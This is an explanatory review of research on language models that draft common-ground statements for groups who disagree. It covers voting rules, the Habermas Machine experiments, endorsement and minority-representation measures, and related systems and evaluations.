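# Can Language Models Write Statements of Common Ground, and How Can It Be Measured?

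## The task: one statement for people who disagree

A common-ground statement is a short text that people who disagree about a question can all accept. Mediators and the organisers of citizens' assemblies write such statements by hand. Since 2022 researchers have also used language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing, to write them. The model takes the participants' opinions, usually a paragraph from each, and produces one text. Researchers call this text a consensus statement, a group statement or a bridging statement, and they disagree about what makes a good one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) remark in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that nobody has properly defined what it means for a voting rule to find common ground.

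In an early study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the United Kingdom about policy questions, including whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted lower limits and better enforcement in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits generally, because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. The third thought the limits were mostly right and liked the reduced ones around schools and parks. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people should learn more about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution.

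All three participants could find part of their own opinion in that text, but the one who had answered yes would also have to accept an opening sentence that amounts to no. Bakker and colleagues drew the example at random from their divisive questions, so it is probably typical. It is unclear whether the text states common ground or a majority view with a concession added.

Common ground has to be a single position that people on both sides of a disagreement can hold, perhaps "limits near schools should be low, and the police should enforce them". A majority position is whatever more than half the group would pick, such as "speed limits should stay as they are". A neutral summary reports the disagreement without resolving it, as in "two participants think the limits broadly right and one wants them lower". A slate is a set of statements that together represent a population, such as one for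 lower limits and one for the present limits.

The difference between a summary and a statement of common ground matters most for measurement. An outsider who has read the opinions can check whether a summary is accurate. Bakker and colleagues point out that earlier work on summarising opinions relied on such outsiders and never went back to the people who wrote the opinions. But those people are supposed to accept a statement of common ground, so it is hard to evaluate one without asking them.

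### Candidates without a fixed list

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, traditionally starts from a few alternatives fixed in advance. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues illustrate the drawback with the 2016 Brexit referendum. The ballot offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Some arrangement in between might have had much wider support, but voters could not choose it.

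Opinion polls have the same problem, and *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the attempts to get around it. Deliberative polls gave people time to learn and argue before answering, but kept the fixed options. Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh replace those options with statements that participants write and vote on, and an algorithm picks out the ones that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. These platforms can only choose among statements that participants wrote, whereas a language model can write a new one, including one that combines two opinions their holders thought incompatible.

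When a language model writes a new statement, nobody has voted on it yet. Fish and colleagues therefore also use the model to predict, from a person's own words, how much that person would like any given statement. Errors in these predictions lead to errors in the vote count. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, in which case the count will favour everyone else.

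There are two main ways to arrive at the single text. In the first, a model writes several candidates, the participants rank them (or a model predicts their rankings), and a voting rule selects one. The Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), works this way. In the second, a model reads the opinions, or a batch of existing statements, and writes the final text itself, which Chooi and colleagues call a generative voting rule. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a hybrid that builds the statement piece by piece and weighs every participant's preferences at each step.

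An advantage of selection is that anyone can inspect the rule and replace it, but no rule can make up for a poor set of candidates. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the Habermas Machine has no mechanism to make its candidates diverse, except that it can't propose exactly the same text twice.

### Four voting rules

Bakker and colleagues' system predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate statement and picked the one with the highest average score. Averaging treats one person's "strongly agree" as equal to another's, and it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Later work therefore mostly uses rankings. A preference profile is the full set of voters' rankings of the alternatives, and a voting rule uses the profile to choose a winner. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) concisely defines the four voting rules discussed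 below.

Plurality looks only at first places. The alternative that most voters put on top wins, and the rest of each ranking has no effect.

Each round of instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. The last alternative left wins.

The Borda count gives each alternative points for its position in each voter's ranking. With four alternatives, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. The alternative with the highest total wins.

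For each pair of alternatives, the Schulze method counts how many voters prefer each one, and the difference is the margin. An alternative that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, and Schulze elects it. But majorities can run in a circle, which leaves no Condorcet winner. Suppose X beats Y by 3 votes, Y beats W by 5, and W beats X by 1. The method then looks at chains of comparisons and gives each chain the strength of its smallest margin (Schulze, 2018, *The Schulze Method of Voting*). The chain from X to W through Y has strength 3, and W's direct win over X has strength 1, so X finishes ahead of W. X also finishes ahead of Y, by 3 to 1, because the chain from Y back to X includes W's 1-vote win, so X is elected.

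### Five voters and four statements

Now suppose that five people have to settle on one statement about speed limits. Statement A keeps every limit as it is, M lowers the limits near schools, B lowers them on all roads, and Z halves them on all roads. The rankings are these:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | M | B | Z |
| Two | B | M | Z | A |

Plurality elects A, with three first places against two for B. Instant runoff also elects A, after removing M and Z, which have no first places, and then B. A beats each of the others three to two in head-to-head votes, so it is the Condorcet winner and Schulze elects it too. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that an alternative ranked first by more than half the voters is always the only Schulze winner. But two of the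 five voters rank A last, below even the proposal to halve every limit.

Borda gives A 9 points, M 10, B 9 and Z 2. It elects M, which nobody ranks first and everybody ranks second.

Borda chooses the compromise, M, only because an extreme proposal, Z, is on the list. Every voter ranks Z below both M and B, yet removing it changes the scores to 6 for A, 5 for M and 4 for B, so A wins. Borda's choice of M therefore doesn't show that it found common ground the other rules missed. Losing statements can change the results of real votes too. Delemazure examined 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, in each of which five people had ranked four statements. Removing some losing statement changed the result in 22 per cent of the votes under Borda, 26 per cent under plurality, 10 per cent under instant runoff, and 5 per cent under Ranked Pairs, a pairwise rule that Delemazure expects to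 behave much like Schulze. When a language model writes the list, the losing statements it includes can therefore affect which statement wins.

A model that answers the same request many times will produce near-copies, which can also change the winner. If it writes statement A in three wordings and each of A's three supporters prefers a different one, B now wins under plurality, with two first places against one for each version of A. Under Borda, copies help A instead. If the list contains just one duplicate of A, which every voter ranks directly below the original, A overtakes M by 14 points to 12.

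A voting rule is clone-independent if near-identical candidates cannot split the vote or otherwise change the result. In the strict definition, two candidates are clones when every voter ranks them next to each other, and removing one must not change the result, except that if the removed clone was the winner, the other may win in its place. Instant runoff and Schulze meet this condition, but plurality and Borda do not. Tessler and colleagues wanted this property for the Habermas Machine, which uses Schulze, so that very similar statements would not divide their supporters.

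Delemazure found at least one pair of perfect clones in 36.5 per cent of the Habermas Machine votes, about twice the 17.3 per cent that random rankings would give, so the concern about clones is real. Clones in this sense need not be similar texts. In the five-voter example, M and B are clones because all five voters happen to rank them side by side. The guarantee covers only exact clones. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, neither instant runoff nor Schulze is independent of approximate clones, however close the approximation. Instant runoff did better in practice than this theorem might suggest. For pairs that all but one of the five voters ranked together, it passed the test 85 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for Borda and 73 per cent for plurality.

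Chooi and colleagues doubt that clone-independence is desirable here. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable, a clone-independent rule treats the 99 as one. The insult then wins if a slight majority prefers it. They think the rule should take into account that the model almost never produces such a statement. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that what the model tends to write is a fair guide to what people find acceptable, and they themselves say that voters must be able to accept the source of the statements.

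Three of the five people like A best, so a majority prefers it to each of the other three statements. That might be enough if the group had to make a decision tonight, but A looks wrong as a statement in the name of all five. Chooi and colleagues make the same objection to Schulze, which they say will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. M is the more natural choice for a statement of common ground, but the rankings do not show that anyone would sign it. Someone who ranks a statement second of four may find it nearly as good as their favourite, or may reject it and find it only the least bad of the remaining three, and their ballot would look the same in both cases.

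Researchers have tried to settle such questions with four kinds of measure. The most direct is endorsement, which means asking the people concerned whether they agree with the statement. Another is to check whether the wording reflects the minority's opinions at all (here, the minority is the two people who want lower limits on all roads).

Another kind of measure is based on approval from opposing groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simple version, a bridging score equal to the lower of two groups' agreement rates. If each of the five voters agrees with their own top two statements, M scores 1 and the others score 0, but if each agrees only with their favourite, every statement scores 0.

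The remaining measure, from voting theory, is whether a statement is in the proportional veto core. This is the set of statements that no group of voters can block when each group's power to block grows with its size. Under this standard, the two voters who rank A last may be able to block it, even though they can't outvote the other three.

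## Endorsement by the people concerned

Researchers measure endorsement by privately asking each group member either how far they agree with a statement, usually on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or which of two statements they prefer. The best-known numbers in this research are win rates, but these are weaker evidence of common ground than ratings because a preference, like a ranking, doesn't show acceptance.

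### A model trained on agreement

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 152 questions, mostly on British policy, used Chinchilla to generate 3,500 more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory replies. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into 746 groups.

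Each participant first rated a one-sentence position on the question, which showed how divided the group was. After writing an opinion, the participant rated several candidate statements for agreement and quality. Everyone did all the ratings twice so that the researchers could exclude people with inconsistent answers when training on the agreement ratings.

The researchers used these ratings to train two models. The first, a version of Chinchilla, writes the candidates. They trained it only on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, and ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted candidates that took a variety of stances. The second, a reward model, takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a single score that predicts how much that person will like the candidate. They trained it to predict which of two statements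 a person had rated higher.

To pick one of 16 candidates, the system has to combine the predicted scores of the whole group into one number. Economists call a formula that does this a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{p}+u_2^{p}+\dots+u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ in a group of $n$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily low scores count. With $\alpha=0$ the formula is the average, which the main version of the system used. With $\alpha=1$ the exponent is undefined, so the $n$th root of the product of the scores replaces the formula. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the lowest score counts. Suppose the predicted scores of three people are 7, 7 and 1 for one statement and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first statement ranks higher by the average (5 to about 4.7), but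 the second ranks higher by the root of the product (about 4.6 to 3.7) and by the lowest score (4 to 1).

Bakker and colleagues tested several of these formulas on new groups and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one, even though the formula determines how much a dissenter counts. Perhaps the 16 candidates were so alike that every formula tended to select similar texts.

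Participants preferred the full system's statements to those of an ordinary Chinchilla model more than 70 per cent of the time, whether that model was given only instructions or instructions and three examples. The full system had only a small advantage in the more demanding comparison, against the same fine-tuned model without the selection step. In a regression on the agreement ratings, selection had a coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the fine-tuning before it.

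Bakker and colleagues also let participants rate the other members' opinions alongside the model's statements. On average, people agreed more with the statements than with the opinions 78 per cent of the time, and they agreed more with the best statement than with the best opinion 65 per cent of the time. This is a weak test, because the people who wrote the opinions were arguing for their own views and had no reason to seek agreement.

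The absolute figures are more informative. About half of the discussions were divisive, meaning that members disagreed about the initial position. In 40.8 per cent of those, the model wrote at least one statement that every member agreed with, if only "somewhat". That is an impressive share for groups that began divided, though still less than half.

A model could also score well by writing platitudes that would please any group. To check this, Bakker and colleagues silently left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included ones did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, though both rated the statements' quality about the same. So the model does use the specific opinions it receives. But the difference is small, and much of the approval probably comes from features that would appeal even to people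 whose opinions the model did not receive.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler and colleagues kept the pair of models, replaced the averaging with a simulated election, and added a round of criticism. A group, usually of five, spends about 15 minutes on a question. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and these opinions average 65 words. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses them to write 16 candidate statements. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model then predicts how each participant would rank all 16, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

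The system repeats this simulated election several times to give the participants several winners to compare. They rate and rank these winners, and a second Schulze count selects one statement using their real rankings. Each participant then writes a private critique of it. The system uses the critiques, the opinions and the first winner to write new candidates, then runs the elections again. Finally, each participant chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The participants knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

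The reward model's predictions therefore determine which statements the group sees, and the group chooses among those. If the model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person can still vote against the statements shown, but can't vote for a candidate that lost in the simulation. Chooi and colleagues' objection that the Schulze method can override a minority applies to both stages, because both use that method.

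*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an assessment of the system published by members of the same team in January 2026, credits the simulated election with most of the high endorsement. This suggests that endorsement depends a good deal on how well the reward model predicts, although in the earlier study selection added less than fine-tuning did. Tessler and colleagues found that their system did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. The assessment attributes this to the small reward model having learned from real participants' preferences. Gemini 1.5 is from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do.

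### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they were trained to write group statements and promised a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine.

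Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. They also agreed with the machine's statement more strongly and thought it better written and argued. The margin is modest, and it applies only to first drafts, since this experiment had no critique round. It is an open question how the system would compare with an experienced mediator who could go back to the participants with a second draft.

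The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the mediators' statements, and length raised every kind of rating. The researchers had tried to prevent this difference in length by encouraging the mediators to write more. When they controlled for length statistically, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements, so length can't be the whole explanation.

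A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the same texts. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. On this evidence, the machine's advantage was mostly in writing clearly and in keeping the writer's opinion out, which an amateur mediator with views on the subject may find hard. These advantages are real, but they do not show that the machine found positions a human mediator would have missed.

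### Revisions

The critique round had a larger effect than replacing the human mediator. In three further groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first draft in between 64 and 68 per cent of their final choices.

People may, however, like the revision simply because they worked for it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment, with 245 people, to rule this out. Everyone wrote critiques, then compared statements from a version of the system that had received them with statements from a version that had not. The effort was the same in both cases, and people still gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of the critiques, again after a correction for length.

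I would be hard to explain that result by anything except the content of the critiques.

 

### Changes of opinion

The researchers also asked whether groups ended up less divided. Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a plain position such as "Taxes are too high". The group agreement index is the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60.

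After discussions with the Habermas Machine, the index rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group split three to two raises it by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In one of the three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two sets showed similar shifts.

For comparison, another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their index did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduces disagreement more than reading other people's views does. However, these people also had no critique round, and criticising a draft may change minds by itself. The experiment with human mediators had no critiques either, and an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged after the rounds that the human mediator's statement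 won. If that result holds, a single proposal from a mediator is enough to bring people closer together, and it matters little whether a person or a machine writes it.

As opinions converged, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so some of the new unanimity came from dissenters joining the majority. This makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a high final rating may mean that the statement fitted people's initial opinions or that some people changed their opinions to fit the statement. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly had also moved more towards the others' initial views. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift, but people already inclined to shift may also rate statements more generously.

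In 60.3 per cent of cases, participants said that their view had not changed, and in 30.1 per cent that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. This may be the strongest evidence of endorsement in the study, because the alternative was the participant's own writing. It is also evidence that a polished statement can express a person's opinion better than a paragraph they typed in five minutes.

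### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 of the participants to match the UK population. These 200 met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Only they were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI and deliberation, describes all the participants that way.

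Tessler and colleagues found similar levels of endorsement here and a similar rise in group agreement. Because all the groups discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. There was weaker evidence that support rose for a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and encouraging national pride, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

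British voters would usually call four of these five shifts left-wing, so it matters whether the participants persuaded each other or the model persuaded them. To find out, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used those numbers to place the text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion moved further towards agreement. The estimated effect was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

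This is only partly reassuring. The placement on the line is a rough measure, which makes a real effect harder to detect. For the participants' own opinions, it explained about 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The check also compares groups with one another, so it would miss a persuasive slant that was equally present in every group's statements, for example in which arguments the model included.

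### What people mean when they agree

The rating question, "do you personally agree with this statement?", seems to be about content. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it came out of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* treats this as a legitimate kind of common ground. It uses the idea from linguistics that people can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it, and it allows for participants accepting an outcome as legitimate without agreeing on its content.

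The same rating can reflect two different attitudes. Suppose someone who wants lower speed limits on all roads gives "somewhat agree" to a statement that would lower them only near schools. They may think the statement is right but incomplete, or they may think it is wrong but accept that everyone had a fair hearing and that this is what the group settled on. An organiser who wants to know whether the group supports the policy needs to distinguish these attitudes, but one who only wants a starting point for negotiation may not.

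Two of the experiments show that fairness of process can't explain all of the approval, because in both the procedure was the same and only the text differed. In one, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some people's opinions, and those people agreed less with the statements. In the other, people compared statements written with and without their critiques and preferred those that used the critiques.

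Endorsement is also hard to separate from quality. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which received more top marks for quality as well. People may agree with a text because it is sensible and well written, or they may rate the writing highly because they agree with it.

All these results are averages, and common ground is supposed to include everyone. An average rating can go up while one member of the five strongly disagrees. Even with the rise in unanimity, more than 60 per cent of the groups in that set still had someone on the other side or undecided at the end. Bakker and colleagues did look at the lowest rating in each group, where their system also beat its rivals, but doing better by the strongest dissenter does not mean that the dissenter accepted the statement. (Tessler and colleagues approach the problem differently,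 by measuring how much weight the wording gives to minority opinions.)

Larger groups may get vaguer statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a system that seeks endorsement from many people could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in two more rounds. The residents could inspect the text at each stage, but they would all have to vote on the final version before anyone could say that they endorsed it, because a person may accept their own table's statement and dislike the merged one.

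The participants also had nothing at stake. The assessment doesn't show whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome affected real policy, or would misstate their opinions to shift the statement in their favour. It is also unclear who would take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI in general. As *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes, the survey did not test any AI output, so the sceptics might change their minds after seeing some. If the sceptics don't take part, endorsement rates will be measured among the people most disposed to endorse.

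### Trials and systems since 2024

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. Participants used the Remesh platform to write answers and vote on them. An algorithm estimated the missing votes, and the organisers selected answers with support across the groups. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series extracted the separate ideas from these answers and rewrote them, keeping the participants' wording where possible. Human experts reviewed the results, and the participants then voted on the finished statements.

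The process produced five statements addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each supported by at least 84 per cent of the participants on every side. The participants were people in a violent conflict, voting on texts issued in their name. Their votes are weaker evidence of what the language model contributed, because the organisers had already picked out ideas with broad support before the model rewrote them, and did not compare the results with statements edited by a person. The participants were also peacebuilders, who are presumably more willing than most to look for common ground. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research.

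Habermolt, by contrast, is a public website where AI agents mostly take people's place in the same kind of process. Each user has an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while they are away (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). The agents write opinions and candidate statements and rank the candidates, and the site picks the winner using the Schulze method. By late May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

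Endorsement on Habermolt is a prediction, as it is in the Habermas Machine's simulated election, but no human vote has to follow. Users can correct what their agent has said, and a weekly email invites them to. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have found the opinions accurate, or may not have looked at them. Some evidence suggests that the opinions were not accurate. Those that agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes just 33 opinions from such interviews.

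Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, on ten deliberations. They conclude that statements which represent everyone tend to be vague, and that statements specific enough for a policymaker to act on tend to lose some people's support. Two language models judged each statement from the position of each agent, and they disagreed sharply about statements written under instructions to be specific. GPT-5.4-mini preferred these to ordinary single-prompt statements in only 26 per cent of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred them in 87 per cent. The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it here comes largely from GPT-5.4-mini's judgements.

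There are good reasons to distrust language models as judges in general. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people in the United States, had language models summarise them, and asked 4,500 participants to judge the summaries, including on how well they represented people's views. Ready-made language models that rated the same summaries agreed only weakly with the human judges. A small model trained on the human ratings did better, which is consistent with the results from the Habermas Machine's reward model.

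Several recent studies evaluate statements without asking the people concerned. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) had 50 Americans rate compromises between the views of two other people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used gpt-5.6-luna, a recent OpenAI model, to write bridging statements and had simulated lawmakers compare them with a party's own press releases.

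In the largest human trial of recent models, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers that models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to political questions. Answers that gave each side a paragraph could win high approval from both. This is slightly different from endorsing a statement of common ground, because participants rated a chatbot's answers to somebody else's question, and people can approve of such an answer as a fair summary without accepting any position in it.

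## Whether minority opinions reach the text

Because a high average rating can hide a dissenter, some researchers also check how much of each person's opinion is in the wording.

### The weight of the minority

Tessler and colleagues did this for the Habermas Machine with the same axis between "agree" and "disagree" that they used to check whether the model was persuading people. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, here 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The axis is the line between the vectors of two reference texts, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." and its opposite. Projecting a text's vector onto the axis gives one number, the text's position. The analysis below does not use the rest of the vector, called the residual.

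They then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted mix of the positions of the members' opinions:

$$s\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,p_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1$$

Here $s$ is the position of the statement, $p_i$ is the position of person $i$'s opinion, and $w_i$ is the weight of that opinion. The minority consists of the members whose initial rating was on the less popular side of neutral, and its weight is the sum of their $w_i$. Suppose positions run from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), with three people at 0.8 and two at 0.3. A statement at 0.6 gives the minority a weight of 0.4, which equals its share of the group, while a statement at 0.7 gives it a weight of 0.2, half its share.

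Real opinions are more scattered than this, and many sets of weights could produce the same position for a single statement. The researchers therefore estimated the weights by regression across many groups, separately for each kind of split (one dissenter in five, two in five and so on), and averaged the results.

The minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, more than its share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. They also found that 96 per cent of the statements lay within the range of their group's opinions, but a statement that just repeated the majority's view would also lie within that range.

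The outside raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in including the minority's view. This is consistent with the regression, because the raters judged only first drafts, and an amateur mediator may also give the minority roughly its share. The ratings don't show whether a reader would notice the minority's extra weight in the revisions.

Whether 0.36 is fair depends on the standard. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) scores news summaries both on whether each political side gets equal space and on whether the sides keep their proportions from the source articles. The revised statements give the minority more than its proportional share but less than an equal one. Proportionality is an odd target for a text that everyone is supposed to accept, because the result can still be far from the minority's view. With four opinions at 0.8 and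 one at 0.2, the proportional statement is at 0.68.

### What one axis leaves out

A text's position indicates how far it leans towards yes or no. Reasons, conditions and proposals mostly end up in the residual. A statement on speed limits that dropped all the minority's reasons and said only that there are good arguments on both sides would probably land near the middle of the axis. The regression would then give the minority a substantial weight, although the text contained nothing the minority had written. Conversely, the minority can get little weight when a statement adopts a dissenter's practical proposal but sides with the majority on the main question.

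The method also overlooks anyone who agrees with the majority for unusual reasons, since it defines the minority by the answer alone.

Chooi and colleagues object that the result holds only on average across the experiments, whereas a claim of common ground requires a guarantee in every deliberation. The average weight could be 0.29 even if dissenters in some groups had no influence, as long as dissenters in other groups had more than their share. The regression can't identify those groups because a single statement doesn't provide enough information to estimate the weights of five people.

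### A judge trained on people's ratings

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which trained a small model on human ratings of summaries, does not use a single axis. Its ten questions, half of them yes-or-no, range from tipping to refugee policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of people's opinions on these questions. For each summary, six new participants wrote their own opinion and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, then compared it with a second summary on the same criteria.

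The trained judge, a version of the language model DeBERTa, learned from 80 per cent of these responses to predict the four scores from a question, an opinion and a summary. On the remaining responses, its scores for representativeness had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's own scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5, given five examples, reached 0.37. On two topics absent from the training data, phones in schools and flexible working, the trained judge's correlation fell to 0.20. It is accurate enough to compare averages over many opinions on topics in its training data, but not to determine whether a summary represents a particular person.

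The researchers used this judge to compare 18 models. Average scores across all four measures ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. The scores improved as the number of input opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To test whether minority opinions were lost, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined the minority in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes. Second, they embedded the opinions and looked for outliers, which lie in a sparser region than their 20 nearest neighbours. They searched for outliers separately within the positive, negative and neutral answers about tariffs, and within each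 of eight topics in the answers about AI.

Self-described minorities scored lower on representativeness than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. In a further test on all ten original questions, the average gap for outliers was 0.036, and all 18 models had gaps between 0.031 and 0.040. Random sets of the same number of opinions differed from the rest by only about 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the result.

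These gaps are consistent but small. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and 0.08 to about 0.6 points. The true gaps may be larger, because an imperfect judge's scores tend to stay close to the average. They may also be smaller, because the judge may have learned to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The people whose ratings trained it had not contributed to the summaries they rated, so those with unusual opinions would seldom have seen their views included.

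These may also not be the minorities that matter. The two groups, self-described minority members and outliers, overlap by less than 10 per cent. One self-described minority member was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, which is not a rare view. One outlier used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of how AI has changed a thousand lives can reasonably leave that out. On tariffs, the outlier search finds people with unusual reasoning within each camp, not the members of the smaller camp. Neither definition therefore matches Tessler and colleagues' minority, the people on the less popular side of the question.

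### Who gets lost, and what helps

Canada's government used language models, with human review, to process the responses to a public consultation on its AI strategy. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared 5,253 of the responses about education and trust in AI with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. A response's coverage score is the similarity between its vector and that of the closest summary sentence. For a baseline, Mahajan used six randomly drawn responses as the summary and repeated the draw 2,000 times. The official summaries scored 9.1 and 8.0 per cent lower than the baseline.

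The random responses may have an advantage from style alone, because members of the public may write more like one another than like a ministry. Mahajan does find that a response's length and rhetorical register help to predict its coverage. The paper also counts 16.9 and 15.3 per cent of participants as effectively excluded, but these figures are not very informative. The cut-off is one standard deviation below the average score, and about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped distribution lies below that point, so a much better summary could produce the same percentage.

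The people who fall below the cut-off include 88 per cent of those in a cluster expressing distrust of technology and its oversight, and 79 per cent of those in a cluster criticising educational technology, but nobody in the clusters about workforce skills and building public trust. Mahajan goes too far in calling this pattern unambiguous, because under 1 per cent of a cluster labelled as sceptical of AI in education fell below the cut-off, while half of a cluster about transparency and regulation did. Still, the summaries clearly covered some kinds of criticism badly.

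Similarity scores can also rate a summary that misstates or omits a speaker's view above a legitimate paraphrase. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A common similarity score gives 0.79 to a faithful summary, 0.72 to one that swaps John's and Paul's positions, 0.71 to one that omits Ringo, and 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. The paper's alternative measure uses a language model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. The swapped version then drops to 0.50 and the one without Ringo to 0.51, but the paraphrase gets just 0.56, so the gap between rewording and omission is still small.

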